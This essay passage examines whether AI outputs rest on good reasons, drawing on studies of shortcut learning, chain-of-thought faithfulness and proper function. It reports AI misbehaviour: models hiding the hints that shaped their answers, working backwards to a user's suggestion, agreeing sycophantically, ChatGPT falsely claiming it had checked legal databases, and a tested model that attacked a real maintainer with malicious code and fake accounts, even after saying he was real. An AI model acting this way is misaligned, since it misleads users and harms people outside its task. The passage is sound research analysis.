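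Zech and colleagues instead changed the training data, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia fixed but varying the rate at each of the two hospitals. When both had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The best explanation is that the network had learned to use the hospital as a sign of disease.

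*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a cue more directly. Researchers photographed 130 skin lesions with and without violet surgical ink and gave the pictures to a network approved in Europe as a medical device. Without ink, the network correctly classified 22 of the 23 melanomas and 90 of the 107 harmless moles. With ink, it correctly classified all 23 melanomas but only 49 of the moles. The researchers suggest that ink had appeared more often on melanomas in the network's training pictures. The network recognized one melanoma only in the picture with ink, so that correct output seems to have depended on the ink.

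The researchers also cropped the pictures to remove the ink, and the network then classified 97.2% of the moles correctly, compared with 84.1% in the original unmarked pictures. Cropping must therefore have removed something else that had misled the network, so cropping alone would have been a poor test of the ink's effect.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested networks that detected COVID-19 from X-rays. They swapped the markers showing left or right between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients, which changed the predictions. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so the cutting and pasting alone could not explain the result.

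Researchers can now use image generators to make more complicated changes. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, varying how strongly fluid correlated in the training data with whether the X-ray beam entered from the patient's front or back. They then had a generator redraw each test image as if the beam had come from the other side. This changed 11% of the predictions made by the classifier trained without the artificial correlation, and 47% of those made by the classifier trained with the strongest correlation. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

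The generator sometimes changed other parts of the image too. After it changed the beam's direction, a separate classifier's label for the fluid matched the original record only about 73% of the time, though some of the mismatches were probably classifier errors. These unintended changes may be why 11% of predictions changed even without the artificial correlation. The rise from 11% to 47% is therefore better evidence of reliance on the cue than the 47% alone.

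*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) had the same difficulty. The study used a generator to add a single finding, such as a lung mass, to normal chest X-rays, and this changed four existing models' predictions for all the other diseases tested. But for most findings, radiologists also saw an unintended enlarged heart in 35–50% of the edited images. Some of the models' new predictions may therefore have been correct.

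Models that answer questions in words can also be right because of an accidental cue. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, found 306 multiple-choice questions about medical images in which the correct option was longer or more specific than the others. They reworded the options to remove this difference without changing the medical content or the right answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points, and the models chose the reworded wrong options more often. Some of the models' earlier correct answers had apparently depended on the option's length or specificity.

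### Whether causes inside a network are at the wrong level

One objection to the causal criterion is that a network only multiplies and adds numbers, and that numbers passing between its units could not be reasons. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, makes the corresponding argument about people. He accepts that a person's beliefs depend on the firing of neurons but denies that they are based on it. He argues that electrical and chemical signals do not stand in logical relations to a belief, and that people cannot tell by reflection which neurons are firing or revise the firing by deliberating. He thinks neural firing is like a brain tumour or a meddling neuroscientist, which can cause a belief that happens to fit the believer's evidence but cannot give it a proper basis, because the cause is not a justifying reason.

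The argument does apply to networks, but it isn't enough to establish the objection. Moore allows that brain processes may realise a person's reasons. In that case, her belief still rests on those reasons, which have their effect through her neurons. A defender of the causal criterion can say the same about a network. In the invented example, the candidate reason was the lesion, not the numbers. The engineers changed the lesion and the marker, and the network's calculations were only the means by which these affected the score.

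Moore adds the stricter condition that a reason must cause the belief in virtue of being a good reason. The belief about Sylvia fails this condition because it had its effect by being upsetting. Engineers could partly test for this condition too. A lung lesion with an irregular edge is more likely to be cancer, so they could edit an image to give a smooth lesion an irregular edge and see whether the classifier's score rises. They could also change the brightness of the whole image, which should not affect the score. If the score changes with the features that make the lesion good evidence of cancer and not with others, the output depends on something close to the lesion's value as evidence. This would not show that the classifier recognises the lesion as evidence.

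Access and revision are a bigger obstacle. A doctor who wonders why she believes there is a tumour can usually work out her reasons and reconsider them, but a scan classifier can't do either. But Moore limits his argument to beliefs that people infer from other beliefs. He accepts that beliefs can also rest on perceptions, and that externalists may recognise other kinds of proper basis. A classifier's response to a scan is more like perception than inference, so his argument does not exclude it. Whether anything inside such a system can support or rule out a claim is a further question about reason relations.

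### Whether models are mathematical objects without causes

Buijsman objects on different grounds. He holds that a trained model is an abstract object, which people can define mathematically and run on many different machines, and that abstract objects do not cause anything. Some philosophers describe what happens when a hospital feeds a mammogram into a network as a causal process, and Buijsman agrees that the computer goes through one. But if the model is abstract, explanations of its outputs are not, strictly speaking, causal, and it may seem that no output could meet the causal criterion.

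Buijsman still keeps interventions, however. The output still depends on the input, in the sense that a different input could have led to a different output. He argues that Woodward's conditions can still hold if this kind of dependence replaces causation. The engineers could fill in the same table of scores and draw the same conclusion about the lesion.

One can reason mathematically from a model's outputs to its inputs as well as from inputs to outputs, for example by calculating the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. Basing runs in only one direction, which the mathematics alone does not determine. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Tolliver, a student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes. She could equally have calculated the length from the time, but her belief about the time rests on her belief about the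 length, not the other way around. Buijsman finds the direction in the order of execution, since any computer that runs the model has to process the input before it can reach the output. He is willing to rely on causation in the computer to explain this order.

The causal criterion concerns how a particular output was actually produced. When a doctor asks why a flag appeared on her screen this morning, she is asking about something a particular computer produced from a particular scan. Suppose a memory fault made the computer display "tumour" for a scan to which the model, run correctly, gives a score of 0.10. The fault would explain that flag, but the model's mathematical function could not. Even if the patient had a lesion, the flag would not be based on it. When the computer works properly, the mathematical and causal descriptions agree, so engineers can use either to find out which features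 the model responds to.

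## Whether the reasons a language model states are the ones it used

A scan classifier returns only a label, so engineers have to alter the image to find out what the label was based on. A language model can also write reasons for its answer, but these may not be the ones it used to reach that answer. Researchers call a written explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the answer.

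A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running a calculation on all the text so far, including what it has just written. It is therefore important to distinguish three things:

1. The text a model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought. By the time the model reaches the answer, this text is part of its input, so it can help to cause the answer.
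2. The text a model writes after its answer to explain it. This comes too late to have caused the answer, though it may describe the cause correctly.
3. The calculation inside the model, which produces the answer and both kinds of text.

A language model can immediately answer that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. It presumably hasn't worked through the proof first, and probably gives this answer because so many of its training texts do. If a user then asks why the theorem is true, the model may sketch the proof, but the proof is not why it gave its first answer. Many people also believe the theorem because others say it is true, without having worked through the proof.

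The steps a language model writes before its answer can affect that answer. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, cites results for PaLM, a Google language model, on word problems for children aged 9 to 12. PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems when given one example problem with its answer. When the example also showed the working, PaLM wrote out its own working and solved 58.1%. This gain is hard to explain unless the written steps helped produce the answers.

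Nagel also gave GPT-4 a new problem about how many pizzas to order for a basketball tournament. It worked through the numbers in writing and reached the right answer, 39. When she asked how it had got there, it repeated the same steps in more detail. When she gave it the problem again and told it to answer in one short sentence, it answered 61. Asked to explain, it gave a calculation that came to 41 and then another that came to 64, so neither can be how it reached 61. Nagel concludes that the explanation of 39 was more than confabulation, provided that the written steps were needed to get the answer. GPT-4 could draw on those steps because they were still in the conversation, whereas it had written none for 61.

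Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, is more sceptical. He points out that a model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by predicting tokens, without consulting the weights or internal states that led to the answer. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe. He is right that they don't report the mechanism but, as he notes, people who explain themselves don't report on their neurons either. A reason explanation only has to cite the right considerations, and GPT-4's account of how it reached 39 may well have done so.

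### Explanations written after the answer

To check an explanation against a model's internal calculation, researchers need a way to read that calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of it out of parts called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then suppressed those features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

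Lindsey and colleagues found two calculations running side by side when Haiku added 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, from "something near 36" and "something near 60", and arrived at roughly 92. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers think the explanation doesn't match the calculation because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe the method people learn at school.

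The explanation was wrong about the method but partly right about what the answer depended on. Haiku's answer did depend on the two numbers and on the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, but not on carrying the 1.

An explanation written afterwards can also be right. In another test, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked Haiku to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku answered "visual disturbances", then wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The prompt had not used that word, but features for preeclampsia were active in the model before it answered. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. So the explanation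 named a real cause of the answer. However, Haiku may have got this right only because it reached the same diagnosis again from the same symptoms, without any record of its earlier calculation.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Their examples show that later explanations can be accurate or inaccurate, but don't show how often each occurs.

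A chain of thought can also mislead, even though it comes before the answer. The researchers gave Haiku a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiplying it by 5. In one version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, and the tracing showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written working changed to match. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Haiku did calculate the root and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

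### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Most researchers cannot trace a model's calculation in this detail, so they more commonly plant something in the prompt that affects the answer and check whether the model's text mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young 2026) describes how this method developed. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biases to a set of difficult reasoning questions, for example by having a supposed expert suggest an answer or arranging the worked examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations did not mention it.

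In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, including an opinion from the user and a snippet of grading code that revealed the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

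Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers for which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, it was 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion and 35.5% when the hint was what looked like the model's own earlier answer. These figures are not very precise, because they depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young had found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

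Many reasoning models write a long "thinking" text before a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined both in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A user who saw only the answer would therefore have learned about the hint in only about a third of the cases.

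In all these experiments, the hint is a cause of the answer, because the model answers differently without it. A text that leaves out the hint is therefore incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still have played a part. Suppose a doctor has some evidence for each of two diagnoses and can't decide between them. A colleague's remark tips her towards one, and she writes down the evidence for it without mentioning the colleague. Her notes are incomplete, but her diagnosis still rests partly on the evidence. The experiments do show that the reasons in the text were not enough by themselves to produce the answer, at least when the model could have found the same reasons in the question without the hint.

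*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argued that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that many chains of thought that fail the hint test are merely incomplete, since no short text could list everything that influenced an answer. When one small model tried the same question 16 times with a professor's suggestion in the prompt, the chance that at least one chain of thought mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares.

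They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written text. Let q be a question and t the chain of thought the model writes for it. Let qₕ be the same question with a hint, and tₕ the chain of thought the model writes for that. If p(q, t) is the probability that the model chooses the hinted answer after reading q and t, then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(qₕ, t) − p(q, t)

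indirect effect = p(q, tₕ) − p(q, t).

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the text the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the text the model wrote with it. When the hint was the professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the texts supposedly did not mention the professor. So the written reasons did push the models towards the hinted answer. In a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the text written after a metadata hint pushed slightly away from the hinted answer, so those written reasons can't be what led the model to that answer.

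Zaman and Srivastava used an automatic judge to detect mentions of the hint, but only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all the texts that did. Some of the texts in the analysis may therefore have mentioned the professor after all.

Even if they did not, an indirect effect does not show that the model reached its answer by weighing the evidence. When Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer of 4, it wrote 0.8 because of the hint, then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4. People do something similar when they want to believe a conclusion, look only for arguments in its favour, and are convinced by what they find. Their belief does rest on those arguments, at least according to the simple causal theory of basing, but they would be wrong to say they had reached it by weighing the evidence. Likewise, a chain of thought can be accurate about what the answer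 rests on but misleading about why the model wrote that argument and not another.

### When a model needs the written steps

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought sufficient if it contains everything needed to reach the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. A model can ignore a chain of thought that is sufficient, and a necessary one may still leave out something in the prompt that affected the answer.

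Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's stated reasoning steps were necessary for its answers. They took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. They then counted how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

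| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answers depended on what it had written. The comparison is not quite fair, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the school mathematics questions and verbal claims in the others. But the model still followed only 6.5% of the verbal errors they put into the school mathematics, and it followed 64.5% of the changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation to difficulty. However, the model had followed at most about a quarter of the verbal errors in the harder arithmetic task, so the kind of error seems to matter as well.

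If a model follows the error, its answer depended on the altered step. A model that doesn't follow it may have ignored the written steps, or it may have read them and corrected the mistake, as a careful student would, in which case its answer still depends on them. Jia and Mu tried to separate these two cases with an automatic judge, but the share of right answers that it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded its instructions. The figures are therefore much better evidence that answers to hard questions depend on the written steps than that answers to easy questions do not.

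In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to the easy questions. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal states partway through a chain of thought. They also interrupted the model at the same points and made it answer immediately. Finally, they showed the unfinished text to another model and asked which answer, if any, the text indicated.

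The researchers ran this on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On fairly easy questions that mainly required recall, the probe and the interrupted model could give the final answer almost from the start, long before it was apparent from the text. The text continued to read as if the answer were still undecided. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. This fits the view that the models were working out the answer as they wrote, though GPT-OSS's text lagged behind its internal state even on these questions. Stopping the models once the probe's confidence was high cut up to 80% of the text for the easier questions and 30% for the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

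If a model would have given the same answer after the first few lines of its reasoning, the later lines did not settle the answer, though they may have served as a check. Boppana and colleagues found that models wrote things like "wait" and changed direction almost only in responses where the probe showed large shifts in confidence, so these expressions were not just for show.

The hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested harder ones. METR chose mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added a clue to the answer. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model that then got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs where the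 model needed written steps to understand the clue, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

METR was using a standard it calls relaxed faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it had to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is invented, but the text counts as faithful in the relaxed sense because those steps led to the answer. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, models often failed, even with complex clues. METR had also used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, which may have led them to write about the clues more than they otherwise would.

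Newer models show a similar pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With simple hints, every model sometimes chose the hinted answer without saying why, and did so more often than it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, the difference was never more than about 5 points. Dhoot and Hao point out that some models may have been unable to work out the harder hints. But in a further experiment, models usually wrote out the calculation even when they could have done it silently, so need is not the only reason they show their steps.

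A user can roughly check this on a single problem. If a model usually gets the problem wrong when told to answer at once but right when it writes out its working, the written steps probably helped produce the answer. If it gets the problem right either way, the steps may only illustrate how the answer could be reached.

### How people misreport their reasons

People misreport their reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. The design is much like the hint test, with position as the hint.

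The philosopher Hilary Kornblith concludes from evidence of this sort that people who reflect on their beliefs are often "postulating a variety of reasons we never had". Nagel agrees that this happens, but thinks Kornblith overlooks two kinds of case in which the reasons people give are legitimate. Someone who has just worked through a problem can remember the steps and report them. Someone who used to solve such problems in stages, but now sees the answer immediately, can fairly cite those stages, because the quick judgement is a compressed form of the old reasoning.

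Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 doesn't clearly belong to either kind. Haiku had written no steps to repeat. Its answer might be a compressed form of earlier reasoning if it had first learned to add by carrying and later become faster, but the two calculations that Lindsey and colleagues found show no sign of this.

A model, like a person, may have had reasons for an answer even if its explanation is false, but the comparison has limits. A shopper who invents a reason usually knows what it is to compare two fabrics and may have done so that day, whereas a model can learn to describe a method entirely from other people's descriptions. Researchers can also test a model far more thoroughly than psychologists can test a shopper, because they can return the same model to the same point in its chain of thought, change one line and see what it does.

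### Good arguments that misreport their origin

Suppose a student asks a language model whether 7 divides 1,001 and mentions that a friend thinks it does. The model says yes and adds that 7 × 143 = 1,001. Suppose also that experiments show the model would have agreed with the friend whatever the number was, and that it found the multiplication only afterwards.

The argument is still conclusive. If the student checks the multiplication, she has an excellent reason to believe that 7 divides 1,001, and if she believes it for that reason, her belief is justified. She can be like Miss Knowit, the juror who believed the verdict because of the evidence, even though the model is more like Miss Not. But if the model wrote "I answered yes because 7 × 143 = 1,001", that would be false, since the multiplication is a good normative reason for the answer but isn't why the model gave it. The multiplication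 supports the conclusion regardless of how the model reached its answer.

Nagel and Sarkar disagree about self-explanation, but both support the first verdict. Nagel holds that when people spell out their thinking, others can evaluate it and find the mistakes, and that this is useful wherever the steps came from. Sarkar thinks a model's explanations can help users judge an answer, as long as nobody takes them for descriptions of the mechanism that produced it.

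How an argument was produced matters more when the reader can't check all of it. Nagel recounts the case of Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing in 2023 and was given precedents that did not exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in legal databases such as Westlaw, though it had no access to those databases. A reader can check a multiplication on the page, but a citation supports a legal argument only if a court really decided the case. Schwartz relied on ChatGPT for that premise, so he needed it to have come from a real source.

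Whether the stated reasons are the ones the model used also matters when the argument is not a proof. Suppose a doctor tells a model that she suspects pneumonia, and it correctly writes that the patient's fever, cough and shadow on the X-ray all support that diagnosis. If the model was arguing towards her suggestion, it may have left out the patient's swollen leg and recent long flight, which point to a blood clot in the lung. Omitted facts can easily undermine a diagnosis, unlike a valid proof from true premises. The doctor still has some reason to suspect pneumonia, but she has to look at the rest of the evidence herself to know how strong that reason is.

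A reader who can only tell that an argument sounds convincing is worse off. Imagine that half of the suggestions people make to a model are right, and that it writes a convincing argument for 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. When it produces a convincing argument, the probability that the suggestion is right rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

If the model writes convincing arguments for 90% of the wrong suggestions as well, the probability stays at 50%, and the argument gives such a reader no evidence. (These figures are invented.) Learning that the model tends to argue for whatever the user suggests is a defeater for someone who relies on it in this way, but not for the student who has checked that 7 × 143 = 1,001.

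Some people need to know why a system answered as it did, even if the reason it states is a good one. Suppose Lucie's bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model writes that it turned her down because of her low income, but it was responding to late payments she made in her early twenties. Her income might well justify the refusal. But if she finds a better-paid job and reapplies, she may be turned down again, because the explanation led her to change the wrong thing.

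## Functional criteria: working as intended and responding to reasons

Suppose engineers confirm that Lucie's late payments, not her income, led the model to turn her down. They then know what caused the output, but not yet whether the model was working as it should or whether it would treat late payments sensibly in other applications. The functional criterion covers both questions. Philosophers address the first with theories of proper function, which deal with what a mechanism is supposed to do, and the second with theories of reasons-responsiveness, which deal with how its outputs would change if the relevant considerations changed.

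### Proper function and warrant

Alvin Plantinga imagines a man whose brain lesion causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. The man has no evidence for this, but the process that produces the belief is perfectly reliable, because only people with the lesion undergo it. The belief therefore seems justified under process reliabilism. Plantinga denies that the man knows he has a lesion, because the belief came from a malfunction.

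Plantinga uses the word "warrant" for whatever a true belief needs, in sufficient quantity, to be knowledge. In his Gifford Lectures, he gives four conditions for it:

1. The faculties that produced the belief were working properly.
2. They were working in an environment that suits them.
3. The part of their design plan that governs the belief aims at truth.
4. Beliefs that arise in this way, in such an environment, have a high objective probability of being true.

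A design plan specifies how the faculties should respond to various circumstances and what each response is for. The lesion is not part of such a plan. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* reports an argument by Boyce and Plantinga that beliefs like the man's are true only by accident, because the way they come to be true is accidental relative to the design plan.

The third condition matters most for learned systems. A seriously ill patient may believe she will recover, whatever the odds, because optimism improves her chances. Her mind may be working as it should, but the purpose of the belief is survival, so it lacks warrant even if she recovers.

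Plantinga argues that a satisfactory account of proper function requires a supernatural designer. Peter Graham's version requires only a history of selection. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but only the pumping helps explain why animals still have hearts, so pumping is its function. Similarly, according to *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), a process has the function of reliably forming true beliefs if doing so helps explain why the process persists. On the view Graham states in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, a belief has warrant in the absence of defeaters if it comes from such a process working normally, and the process needs to be reliable only in normal conditions.

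Normal conditions are roughly those in which the process acquired its function. This helps fill a gap in Buijsman's account of reliability, which required a system's success to be non-accidental but left for later an explanation of what makes it so. If a classifier was trained on ordinary chest scans, Graham's theory explains why its success on such scans is no accident and why its failure on static does not count against it. But the theory, like theories of basing, applies only by analogy to a classifier that has no beliefs.

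### What training selects for

Training keeps changes to a network's weights when they reduce its error on the training cases, so in Graham's sense it selects for whatever reduced the error. For a scan classifier, it selects for matching the labels. If the labels came from biopsies, matching them means being right about tumours, at least on those scans. SmartCredit learned from past assessors' scores. If those assessors underrated applicants from certain districts, a network that underrates them too is working as trained, even though its training did not select for correctly predicting who will repay.

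Even accurate labels may not settle what a classifier's function is. Suppose most of the training scans with a metal marker in the corner came from a hospital with many tumour patients. The weights that respond to the marker and the weights that respond to lesions both persisted because they helped to match the labels. This history fits both the claim that training selected the classifier to detect tumours and the claim that training selected it to detect tumours and markers.

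The designers' intentions can settle what a system's function is. The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp hold that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its functions. A system may get a function from what its designers intended or, like a heart, from past successes that explain why it still exists. The designers of the scan classifier wanted it to find tumours, so by that standard it fails in its function whenever it follows the marker, however well this worked in training. But intentions don't change the weights, and a company may sincerely intend its language model to tell the truth while its training methods select for something else.

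Language models first learn to predict text. Suppose that 70% of the texts that mention how long a goldfish's memory lasts give the answer as three seconds, which is a myth, and 30% say something else. If the model gives "three seconds" a probability of p, its average error on these texts, by the usual measure, is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

This is lowest when p = 0.7. The best predictor therefore repeats the myth 70% of the time, and it would have the same error if the myth were true. It works exactly as trained without aiming at truth on this subject.

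Developers then usually train the model to produce outputs that people approve of. In the standard method, which Sarma (2026) describes in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, human annotators rank outputs, a second network learns to predict their rankings as a single score, and further training adjusts the model so that its outputs score higher. Annotators often prefer true answers to false ones, but if they also like answers that agree with them, training will select for agreement too. Sarma cites studies in which models trained this way agreed with users' false statements. Such a model resembles the optimistic patient, since its answer serves a purpose other than truth.

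Language models may still aim at truth in some cases. Graham requires only that forming true beliefs *partly* explain why a process persists. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mechanism for adding 36 and 59 presumably survived training because most of the sums in its training texts were correct, so adding correctly helped to predict them. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which selects directly for correct answers. It therefore makes more sense to ask what the mechanism behind a particular kind of answer was selected for than to ask this about a whole model. The same model may have one mechanism that aims at truth in arithmetic and another that aims at approval when a user shows it a poem.

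### Identical weights reached by chance

Theories of proper function face a well-known objection based on an example of Donald Davidson's. Lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and happens to rearrange its molecules into an exact copy of Davidson. The copy walks out of the swamp and sees a road. Its belief that there is a road ahead seems as well supported as Davidson's would be. Yet nothing designed or selected its eyes and brain, so on these theories they have no proper function, and the belief apparently has no warrant.

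The same thing could in principle happen to a network. Training usually starts from random weights, and one network's random weights could happen to be identical to those of an excellent, fully trained scan classifier. The two networks would give the same output for every scan, but only the trained one would have the function of detecting tumours. The objection requires only that such a match be possible, however unlikely. If each of SmartCredit's 150,000 or so weights were an independent random 16-bit number, the probability of matching them all would be about 1 in 2 to the power of 2,400,000.

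On Graham's definition, the difference need not last. If a hospital tests the lucky network and keeps it because the test shows it is accurate, its accuracy now helps explain why it persists. The network seems to have acquired the function without any change to its weights. Only its outputs from before the test would lack warrant, and nobody had any reason then to trust a network with random weights. The other classifier's training, by contrast, was itself some evidence that it would be accurate. So a system's history matters to a doctor mainly as evidence of its reliability.

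History makes even less difference to whether an output rested on the lesion. If engineers paint out lesions and markers in the same scans, both networks will respond in the same way. A defender of proper function could point out that only the trained network has its dispositions *because* responding that way tends to be right. But it is hard to believe that one of two identical calculations used the lesion as evidence and the other did not.

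### Weak and strong responsiveness

Responsiveness depends on what a system would do now, not on its history, so the two networks are equally responsive. The most influential definitions come from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wanted to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. They take the kind of mechanism that actually led to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and consider other situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the person has a sufficient reason to act differently.

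- **Strong responsiveness.** In every such situation, the person would recognise the reason and act differently because of it.
- **Weak responsiveness.** In at least one such situation, the person would do so.

A single failure shows that a system is not strongly responsive, but no number of successes can prove that it is. If a classifier withdraws the label "tumour" in all of 1,000 randomly chosen scans from which engineers have removed the tumour, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such scans is below about 0.3%, but they can't rule out that it fails on some of them. (With a failure rate of 0.3%, the chance of no failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.) One success is enough to show that a system is weakly responsive, and no number of failures can prove that it isn't.

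Strong responsiveness is too demanding, since it would exclude anyone who has ever kept eating despite seeing a good reason to stop. Weak responsiveness is too easy to meet. *Against Coercion* holds that current reasoning models meet it, and they very probably do, but so does a useless classifier that returns "tumour" for every scan except a completely blank one. A blank scan is a sufficient reason not to report a tumour, and the classifier doesn't report one, so it is weakly responsive by an analogous definition.

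Fischer and Ravizza settled on a standard in between, which separates recognising a reason (receptivity) from acting on it (reactivity). A mechanism must be receptive to reasons in a regular pattern that others can understand, but it has to react to a sufficient reason in only one possible situation. They argue that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

This standard suggests a more useful test for a learned system. Engineers can vary a relevant consideration over many cases and check whether the outputs change in the right direction and by a sensible amount. They can also vary irrelevant details and check whether the outputs stay the same. The test is stricter than Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has reasons if treating it as having them predicts its behavior well.

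### Recognising a reason without acting on it

A recent experiment shows why the distinction between receptivity and reactivity matters for language models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and no harm resulted.

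Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or stopped to ask it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

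The information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions on average, the model said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run.

The maintainer's being real was surely a sufficient reason to stop, so Mythos 5 was not strongly responsive to reasons in this task. The experiment is also good evidence that a model's answers about a consideration can be a poor guide to how that consideration affects its behavior, since someone who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have expected it to stop.

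When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, the other 22 runs suggest that it could react to a reason to stop, so the experiment does not show that it was unable to respond to reasons. The facts about the maintainer had made no difference alone, so the change came from the prohibition, perhaps in combination with those facts.

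This also does not show that Mythos 5 concluded that the person was real and attacked anyway. The question and the attack came in separate runs, and a direct question may trigger a different mechanism from the one that operates during a long task. When the model attacked, it often wrote that its targets were part of the simulation and gave bad arguments for this. Its failure may therefore have been a failure of receptivity, meaning that the mechanism behind the attack never properly registered the reason that the model could state when asked. The model's answers in separate runs cannot settle this, and neither can its written reasoning, which may not match what produced the attack.

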